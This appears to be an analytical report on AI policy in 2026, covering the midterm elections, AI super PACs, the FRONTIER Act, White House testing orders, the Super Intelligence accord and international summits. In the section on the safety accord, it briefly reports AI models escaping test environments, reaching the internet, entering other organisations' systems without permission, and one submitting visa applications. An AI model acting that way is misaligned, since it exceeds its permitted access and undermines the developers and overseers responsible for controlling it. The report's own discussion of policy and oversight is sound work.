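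The ballot measures are clearer because each put one question to voters. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the main House bill on frontier AI, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) that voters in the election backed guardrails for AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The data-center votes are weak support for that. People can object to a data center because of its demand for electricity or land without any view on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Safety tests would not lower their electricity bills, and a ban in one county does not affect models trained in another. Newton similarly pointed out that labs can move their data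 centers to other states or countries.

Transformer, which published Trahan's essay, headlined its own poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". This is some more direct evidence of demand for safety rules, because a slowdown is a policy about AI itself. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and the answer does not show that anyone would change their vote over the issue.

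The anger matters more for its effect on legislators. A member of Congress who fears the AI industry's money or looking hostile to technology can now point to 40 results that suggest voters will forgive some hostility. The anger could also distract from frontier risk, since a Democrat who won a seat by opposing data centers has more reason to work on electricity bills than on tests for dangerous capabilities.

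Local bans on data centers could slow frontier development without any safety law. The slowdown would look like a return to caution, but the models companies still trained would face no new tests. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-center capacity. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that other analysts expected investment to stay strong through 2027.

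### The AI super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan describes two opposing networks of super PACs in the AI industry. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

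Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the South Carolina race is weak evidence of the power of AI money, because Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, including most of those whom either network supported.

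The June primary in New York's 12th district is a better test because only Democrats were competing, so the national swing could not decide it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier safety. Public First spent almost twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting a friendlier candidate.

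Before that vote, Irwin predicted in *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* that a Bores defeat would make other Democrats more afraid of regulating AI. If it did, the fear did not last. Four days after the midterms, Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that the incoming members were preparing many bills. Leading the Future had launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. It can raise more, but legislators now have less reason to fear it.

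### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

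The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. These are frontier risks in the Bletchley sense, and the bill contains nothing on political content. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

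| Developer | Who falls in the tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the government |
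| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which judges at least every six months whether the safeguards are adequate |

Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules, and most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would therefore count as a binding rule.

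The bill is much weaker on testing. It doesn't require a government body to test a model, or an official to approve it, before public release. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess each model for dangerous capabilities and how they use the results to decide on release, and they must follow those frameworks. In effect, companies test their own models, using methods they largely choose within minimum federal requirements. They may publish the results on the day of release, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

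The licensed verifiers would check safeguards independently, but the standard they apply is loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if the verifier put its benefits at $5 billion, though many people would not accept that risk on behalf of the public.

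The strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90, with renewals if the secretary makes a fresh finding. Breaking an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison. This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A cautious future president would therefore have this new power but could not use other powers for the same purpose.

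In exchange, the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. The earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July text has no end date.

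The federal rules could become weaker over time because the under secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall outside the law, and states will have little room to regulate them.

The duties would also start slowly. If Trump signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the first frameworks would be due a year later. Verification would begin a year after the government licensed its first verifier. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, verification would begin in late August 2028 at the earliest, shortly before a presidential election. The practical effect of a law passed in 2027 would therefore be seen mostly under the next president.

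### A stronger bill

Members of both parties have proposed tougher AI rules. The clearest proposal for compulsory government testing came from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models for testing before release. The Department of Energy would run the tests and would have 90 days to set up the programme. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) notes that the testing could be classified, which would suit dangerous subjects such as weapons design.

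The two bills differ on who should look for danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies and the verifiers they hire look for it, and the government steps in when a risk is imminent. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the Senate, a government department looks for it before anyone outside the company can use the model. The Senate bill would be the stronger signal about the reversal because it would delay America's leading companies, and Vance and Trump have resisted such delays.

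Congress has passed neither bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the House bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Counting the votes

A bill needs a simple majority to pass the House, and Democrats have far more than that. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to prevent a final vote. If the president vetoes a bill, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every Democrat supported it.

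| Democratic seats | Republicans needed to pass the bill | Republicans needed to override a veto |
|---|---|---|
| House, 260 | 0 | 30 |
| House, 262 (if they win both runoffs) | 0 | 28 |
| Senate, 53 | 7 | 14 |
| Senate, 54 | 6 | 13 |
| Senate, 56 | 4 | 11 |

Finding four to seven Republican senators looks feasible for a bill that already has Republican sponsors in the House. Overriding a veto would be much harder. Even with 56 Democratic senators, a quarter of Senate Republicans and about one in six House Republicans, or 30 members, would have to defy a president of their own party. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsors would supply only three of those 30 House votes, if they all return to Congress. In practice, a frontier AI law in 2027 therefore needs Trump's signature.

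A federal AI bill also needs to offer Republicans something, and the obvious offer is preemption of state AI laws. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) recounts how Republicans had spent two years pursuing preemption through a White House framework for Congress and an executive order directing the Justice Department to sue states over those laws. The election closed the route to preemption on Republican terms, for at least two years in Rijo's view, but Democrats who want federal duties may still offer a narrower version. They are under no pressure to offer much, because state laws stay in force if the talks fail.

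### Will Congress act?

Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. According to Newsroom America, he predicts that a bill regulating frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. One obstacle has certainly weakened since June, when Hashim doubted in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that the FRONTIER Act's parent draft would advance, partly because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. House Democrats will now control the agenda and can claim the victory themselves.

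Newton is less hopeful, because after 2016 Congress also promised to regulate social media but never passed anything meaningful, which left the job mostly to judges and juries. Rijo expects state laws to survive and multiply rather than give way to a new federal regime. In *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner (2026) separates AI's role in the election from its effect on existing policy debates. The distinction is useful here because a party can win partly on anger at AI and still fail to agree on a law.

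The social media comparison has limits, because Congress now has a detailed bipartisan text on frontier models and parts of the industry also want a federal rulebook. Hashim seems right about the direction but optimistic about the timing. A new Congress must first organise its committees, and Democrats have to settle how much state authority to trade away before they can seek Republican senators' support. A law later in 2027 is more plausible than one in the spring, and it would probably resemble the FRONTIER Act more than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

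Hearings will come sooner, but their significance is easy to overstate. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. Investigations can embarrass a company, but they do not require it to test anything. A bill's title can also mislead, because a "national AI safety standard" might do little except override state laws.

| Event in 2027 | What it would mean for the reversal |
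|---|---|
| Trump signs a law that requires government testing before release | The American side is unwinding |
| Trump signs something close to the FRONTIER Act | A partial unwinding, with binding duties but mostly self-testing |
| Trump signs preemption without federal safety duties | The reversal holds and deepens, because state protections go too |
| Congress passes a strong bill and Trump's veto stands | The reversal holds for now but depends heavily on one president |
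| No frontier law passes | Slight evidence that the reversal is holding |

A veto is the easiest of these signals to misread. It would keep federal policy where it is until at least January 2029, but it would also show that a majority of the House and 60 senators wanted a change. A reversal that depends on the president's veto is unlikely to survive a change of government. If a bill failed because Democrats lost interest in it, that would be better evidence that the reversal will last.

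Inaction by Congress would be only weak evidence that the reversal will last, because it often fails to pass bills that most of its members like. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a signed testing law in 2027 is 5% if the reversal is durable and 30% if it is not. A reader who starts at even odds that the reversal is durable should drop to about 14% if the law passes but rise only to about 58% if it doesn't.

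US state laws and the European Union's AI Act already place safety duties on some frontier developers, so even if Congress passed no AI safety legislation, the West would still have more binding rules than you would expect from Washington's rhetoric.

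## The White House's shifts on testing and oversight

President Trump, who would need to sign any frontier AI law in 2027, changed course on AI several times in 2026. In May he cancelled an order on testing new models just before he was due to sign it, and in June he signed a weaker version. In September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, then signed a safety accord with six AI companies about two weeks later.

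The signal is whether the administration requires developers to test their models or accept outside checks, and whether those requirements remain after the officials who made them leave. By early December 2026, the White House was asking more of developers than at any time since Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but compliance was voluntary.

### From the Action Plan to Mythos

The baseline is America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which assigned the evaluation of frontier models to government bodies and imposed no duties on developers. The administration then tried to preempt state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, after some Republicans in Congress had tried and failed to attach a moratorium to must-pass bills, according to Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's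 AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) counts the White House's March 2026 framework for Congress among the administration's deregulatory efforts.

The exceptional cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model drew the White House towards testing. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or a criminal break into it, so it matters who gets to use the model first. On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Less than a month later, Trump signed an order that *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes as aimed at the cyber risks from models such as Mythos.

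The order's scope supports Sheehan's account, although the order does not name Mythos. The Action Plan had listed biological, chemical and nuclear weapons alongside cyberattacks, but the order's testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities. If concern about frontier risk had revived more generally, the scheme would probably have covered more of that list.

### The cut from 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May, at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he cancelled the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*). He signed the final version on 2 June without a ceremony.

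The draft would have invited companies to give the government 90 days' access to a new model. Politico published it the day after the cancelled ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Companies reportedly feared that such a long wait would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (The Washington Times, 2026). Trump changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, according to reports cited in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

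It is hard to say whether China or the lobbying mattered more, since people who want less regulation often argue that regulation would help China. Sheehan thinks this is mistaken. China has made developers test their models extensively before release, and some waited months for approval, yet over the same years Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones. He does not claim that the rules caused this. China might have caught up sooner without them, so the comparison shows only that a country can regulate AI and still compete.

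The episode also counts against part of Sheehan's theory of safety in parallel, in which each government adopts safeguards for its own reasons, whatever its rival does. By Trump's account, fear of losing ground to China was enough to stop a voluntary scheme. The same fear could more easily stop a compulsory scheme.

### The order of 2 June

Most of the duties in Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) fall on the government. The order gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defences. It also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, which companies can choose to join, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

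The scheme for frontier models begins with a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure, so the scheme is partly a safety test and partly a way to give defenders early access.

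Many accounts, including Sheehan's, say the 30-day period ends at public release. Under the order's text, it ends at release to trusted partners, which could come much earlier. If partners such as banks and power companies received a model 60 days before the public did, the government could have it for up to 90 days before public release, the same as under the abandoned draft. But "up to 30 days" would also allow a single day. The change from 90 to 30 therefore shows how willing Trump was to press the companies, but not how long officials will spend testing a model.

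Developers face no penalty for staying out of the scheme, and they can still release a model that alarms the NSA. The order expressly rules out using the scheme as authority for compulsory licences or approvals. The scheme would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Lawyers nonetheless saw a change of direction. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the voluntary framework could become the basis for something more substantial. A critic in The Blaze called the order "the regulation that will not say its name". The White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach"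 in a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

PPC Land argued that Trump's order has the same logic as the review he had abolished, because in both cases the government sees powerful models before the public does. The comparison is fair about the purpose, but Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results, whereas Trump's only invites them to take part.

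Outsiders also have little way of knowing whether the NSA is testing every major American model or none of them. Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but on 9 September a group of advocates was still asking Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Public silence about the scheme is therefore weak evidence that the government has lost interest.

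### A safety accord under a new name

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also reported incidents. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

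The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that companies should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
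- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord's controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. The accord covers a much wider range of frontier risks than the June order, including a limited form of loss of control. This need not mean that Trump had changed his mind in two weeks, because he could consistently reject talk of human extinction and still want to stop models from breaking into other people's computers.

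The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vance said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Microsoft, which had agreed in May to give CAISI early access to its models, did not sign.

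Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Arnold and Porter pointed out in November that the legal definition had not changed. But the phrase "AI safety" may appear far less often in federal documents after September 2026, even if agencies are doing more safety work than before, so counting it could mislead researchers about American interest in the subject.

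### The task force sets dates

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Its purpose was ambiguous from the start. It would study AI's risks and opportunities, but Deccan Chronicle's headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), emphasized restraining regulators.

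An Anthropic test model prompted the task force's first action by submitting visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, breaches and other problems. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, as Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

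At that meeting the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The last subject is close to what earlier governments called AI safety.

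On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, had replaced xAI on the list.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that keeps watch on the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
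| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| An effort to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The promises are less firm than the dates suggest. The White House said companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the five promises commits a company to publish its auditor's findings.

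### A return to safety or a cheap promise?

The White House may be returning to AI safety without using the word "safety". Between June and December, it went from requesting access to models with strong cyber abilities to requesting outside audits and controls on biological risk and models' behaviour, and then it added deadlines. Outside audits and incident reports are also among the main duties in the FRONTIER Act. Trump might find that bill easier to sign once America's leading developers have accepted some of what it requires. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China.

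But the promises commit the companies and Trump to very little. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, so minimum internal standards may require little new work. Trump can drop the accord without asking Congress or a court, and in May he called off a signing ceremony on the day it was due to happen. The accord could even make a law less likely, because an administration that shares Sacks's view can tell Congress that the companies have already taken responsibility.

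The deadlines at the end of December will provide little evidence about whether the return to safety will last. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might start out thinking that a lasting return and a passing gesture are equally likely. The probability that all six companies hire auditors on time might be 95% if the return is lasting and 85% if it is not. If all six did so, the reader's belief in a lasting return would rise only to about 53%, while if any missed the deadline, it would fall to 25%. A published audit that exposed a serious failure would be much better evidence. If the probability of such an audit were 30% with a lasting return and 5% without one, its publication would raise the reader's belief from 50% to about 86%.

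The accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls work, not whether its model is dangerous, so a company could pass with tidy procedures and weak tests. If an auditor reported a failure, and later evidence showed that the company had fixed it and kept the same auditor, the audit would be hard to dismiss as publicity.

A penalty for breaking the accord would be stronger evidence still, and it would not have to come from Congress. The government could stop buying AI services from a company that broke its promises. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman helps lead the task force, can also sue companies that deceive consumers. It is uncertain whether a broken promise to the White House would count as deceiving consumers, but trying to bring such a case would show that officials meant the accord to have force.

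Staff changes are a fairly weak sign of whether the shift will last, because officials can keep their influence after they leave. Sacks had already left his White House post when he reportedly helped to stop the May draft. A better sign will be whether anyone keeps setting and checking deadlines after the task force's 120 days run out in February. The main test will come in January 2029, when the next president could revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

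The cyber testing is most likely to survive, because any president will want the NSA to know what the most capable models can do to American networks. The June order puts no similar agency behind the wider commitments on biological risk and models' behaviour, which for now are only signed promises. The next administration could therefore inherit serious government testing for hacking and almost none for loss of control, in which case the American retreat from safety would have ended for only one kind of frontier risk.

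## How the India summit and later leaders' meetings treated safety

The accord Trump signed with six AI companies in September goes further on frontier risk than any agreement he made with other governments in 2026. Those agreements came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February and three meetings with Xi Jinping between May and November.

The signal is whether governments promise in a joint text to act on frontier risk, and then do so. The New Delhi declaration contains no such promise. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about incidents, but the public record shows only one session of talks, and nobody seems to have reported any use of the warning channel.

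### A declaration without the word "safety"

India's summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports about $200 billion in new investment and few binding commitments.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), dated 19 February, covers seven themes, including energy efficiency and wider access to computing power. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, and "voluntary" appears ten times.

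The India summit's declaration comes closest to Bletchley's subject, AI safety, in a passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI". There the governments recognise the importance of "security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest, but they mention no particular danger. The practical result is a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that is open to anyone and voluntary to use. A developer could follow the whole passage and still release a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons.

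The missing word would be less noticeable in Chinese, where *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". But the passage doesn't mention frontier risk in either language.

The declaration also omits the International AI Safety Report, the review of scientific evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Governments could have welcomed the report without promising anything, so the omission suggests that safety had become a much lower priority.

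Companies made two voluntary commitments at the summit. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), the first concerned data on how people use AI and on its effects on jobs. Such data is useful to economists, but the commitment differs greatly from the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024, which were about dangerous capabilities.

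The official list of endorsers contains 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, as well as the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a count of 91. MeriTalk, an American outlet on government technology, took the American signature as a sign of a "global shift toward voluntary safety measures". That shift is real, but the declaration contains hardly anything that a specialist in frontier risk would call a safety measure.

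Britain's signature on the New Delhi declaration is harder to explain than America's. The Americans had reportedly disliked the multilateralism of the Paris text a year earlier, and the New Delhi declaration repeatedly stresses national sovereignty and voluntary action, which probably made it easier for them to accept. Britain said it refused to sign in Paris because the text was too weak on national security, but that complaint would apply at least as well to the New Delhi declaration. Either Britain had lowered its demands, or it also had other reasons for refusing in Paris.

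### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The table compares the declarations of the four summits. It combines the two documents from Seoul, a leaders' declaration and a longer ministers' statement.

| Question | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name catastrophic risk? | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes: ministers describe severe risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | No | No |
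| Does it promise testing? | It gives frontier developers a strong responsibility for safety testing | Governments back safety institutes, and companies separately pledge to assess models before release | No | No, only a shared collection of tools |
| Which of the US, Britain and China signed? | All three | The US and Britain | China | All three |
| What was to follow? | Joint research and another meeting in 2024 | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk, before the Paris summit | Other AI conferences, including China's own in Shanghai | Voluntary platforms, with no next summit named |

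Attention to safety fell most between the Seoul and Paris summits, a year before the India summit. Ministers in Seoul wanted to work out how dangerous a model must be before its risk counts as severe. Neither the Paris declaration nor the India declaration takes that work further.

The summit declarations China has signed do not show a growing commitment to safety. China signed the Bletchley declaration, which names catastrophic harm, but not the Seoul texts, which were the most specific from the four summits. It then signed two declarations that avoid the subject. The reversal supposedly began after Seoul, so this record is not evidence against it. But the summits since then have not tested the claim, because no host has asked China to sign a demanding text on frontier risk.

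### India's agenda or a wider shift

A simpler explanation for the New Delhi text is that India wanted a summit about development. The host has the most influence over a summit's subject, and a government that hopes to attract investment and speak for poorer countries has little reason to focus on loss of control over AI. DeepLearning.AI's *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes India trying to become a counterweight to the United States and China, and a decisive shift in focus from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits.

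The drafting history is consistent with this. Officials circulated a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), in Brussels on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text. Its passage on security already had the final wording, so no delegation cut a safety clause at the last minute in New Delhi. The draft's cover note describes it as "revised", so somebody may have cut one earlier.

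The signatures also fit better with the explanation that India, as host, shaped the declaration. China and the United States both signed it. If the China–West reversal had shaped the text, we would expect China to have held out for safety language and the United States to have resisted it. India would probably have produced a similar declaration whether or not the reversal was going to last, so the declaration is little evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

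India's priorities do not fully explain the New Delhi statement's treatment of safety. France also had other priorities, yet the Paris statement still included praise for the safety work at Bletchley and Seoul. The New Delhi statement had no such praise, and Britain signed it anyway, despite having founded the summit series to deal with frontier risk. This is weak evidence for the Western half of the reversal, but China also accepted the omission, which is equally weak evidence against the Chinese half.

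### What a stronger text would contain

Switzerland has said it will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The word "safety" could easily return there, but that might be as weak a signal as its disappearance was, because the Swiss also have an agenda.

The Geneva text would count as a signal only if it named at least one frontier risk and committed governments to having a named body test models for it before release, starting on a stated date. No court would enforce this commitment, but outsiders could check whether the body existed and had tested anything, which they can't do with a promise to promote trustworthy AI.

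If China accepted the clause and the United States refused to sign because of it, that would be a much better sign of a lasting reversal than the Paris signatures were. If both signed, the contrast would be narrowing because the West had moved. A Chinese refusal would support the sceptics, especially if Beijing kept giving speeches about human control.

Successive drafts could be more informative than the final text. If a testing clause appeared in January and was gone by the summit, that would show someone thought it worth opposing. Drafts rarely name who objected, so reporters would still have to find out.

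China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 to bring countries together on developing and governing AI. Its likely home is Shanghai. The organization would be evidence about China's stance on frontier risk only if its founding texts gave it a job such as running shared tests for dangerous capabilities or collecting reports of serious incidents. A general commitment to *anquan* would not be enough, because members could satisfy it by controlling content. Without such a job, the organization would mainly confirm the undisputed point that China wants a larger say in the rules.

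### An agreement to talk

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A month later, Washington had still not issued a matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) pointed out.

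US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did speak about AI, however, saying in an interview during the visit that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking" (quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, 2026). He wanted a protocol that would keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. That is a real frontier risk, but addressing it requires the least of either government, because the danger comes from third parties. A protocol for models that escape their developers' control would be more awkward to discuss.

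DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion said critics expected Beijing to use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls, and conceded that they might be right. The contributor thought the two sides might still agree on a limited measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which both could want for their own protection.

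American and Chinese officials had already held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of June 2026. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington.

Asia Society blames the makeup of the Geneva delegations, which came from foreign ministries and the White House security staff and had neither the technical knowledge to assess a frontier model nor authority over the companies that build them. Both governments still split this knowledge and authority among different bodies. In Washington, CAISI knows how to test frontier models but cannot block a release, while the security agencies have more influence but less testing experience. In Beijing, no single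 body is clearly responsible for judging frontier risk. Even if both delegations sincerely agreed that every new model should pass a test for whether it helps with biological weapons, neither could order a developer to run it.

On this account, support from leaders produces "a channel, not a process". The argument is more persuasive about the speed of the talks than about their prospects. Governments can reorganise quickly when they want to, as the June executive order on cyber testing showed, and Asia Society itself accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental. Still, outsiders can watch for whether technical agencies with permanent staff lead the dialogue, because it would then be more likely to outlast Trump than if it depended on his friendship with Xi.

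Cyberattacks are a sensitive topic for the United States and China to discuss because American officials accuse China of hacking infrastructure and copying American models. Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear dangers may be easier to begin with, since neither government wants other groups to acquire such weapons. But the new US federal testing scheme covers only cyber capabilities, so the newest American testing work is in the area the United States can least comfortably share with China.

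### The September agreement

The first session of the new dialogue took place in September, during the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry announced on the 24th that officials had discussed AI during the eighth round of economic talks in the United States. The ministry gave no agenda for that part of the meeting. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a Chinese source close to the negotiations as saying that there had been very little time and that the two sides planned to discuss specific problems in November.

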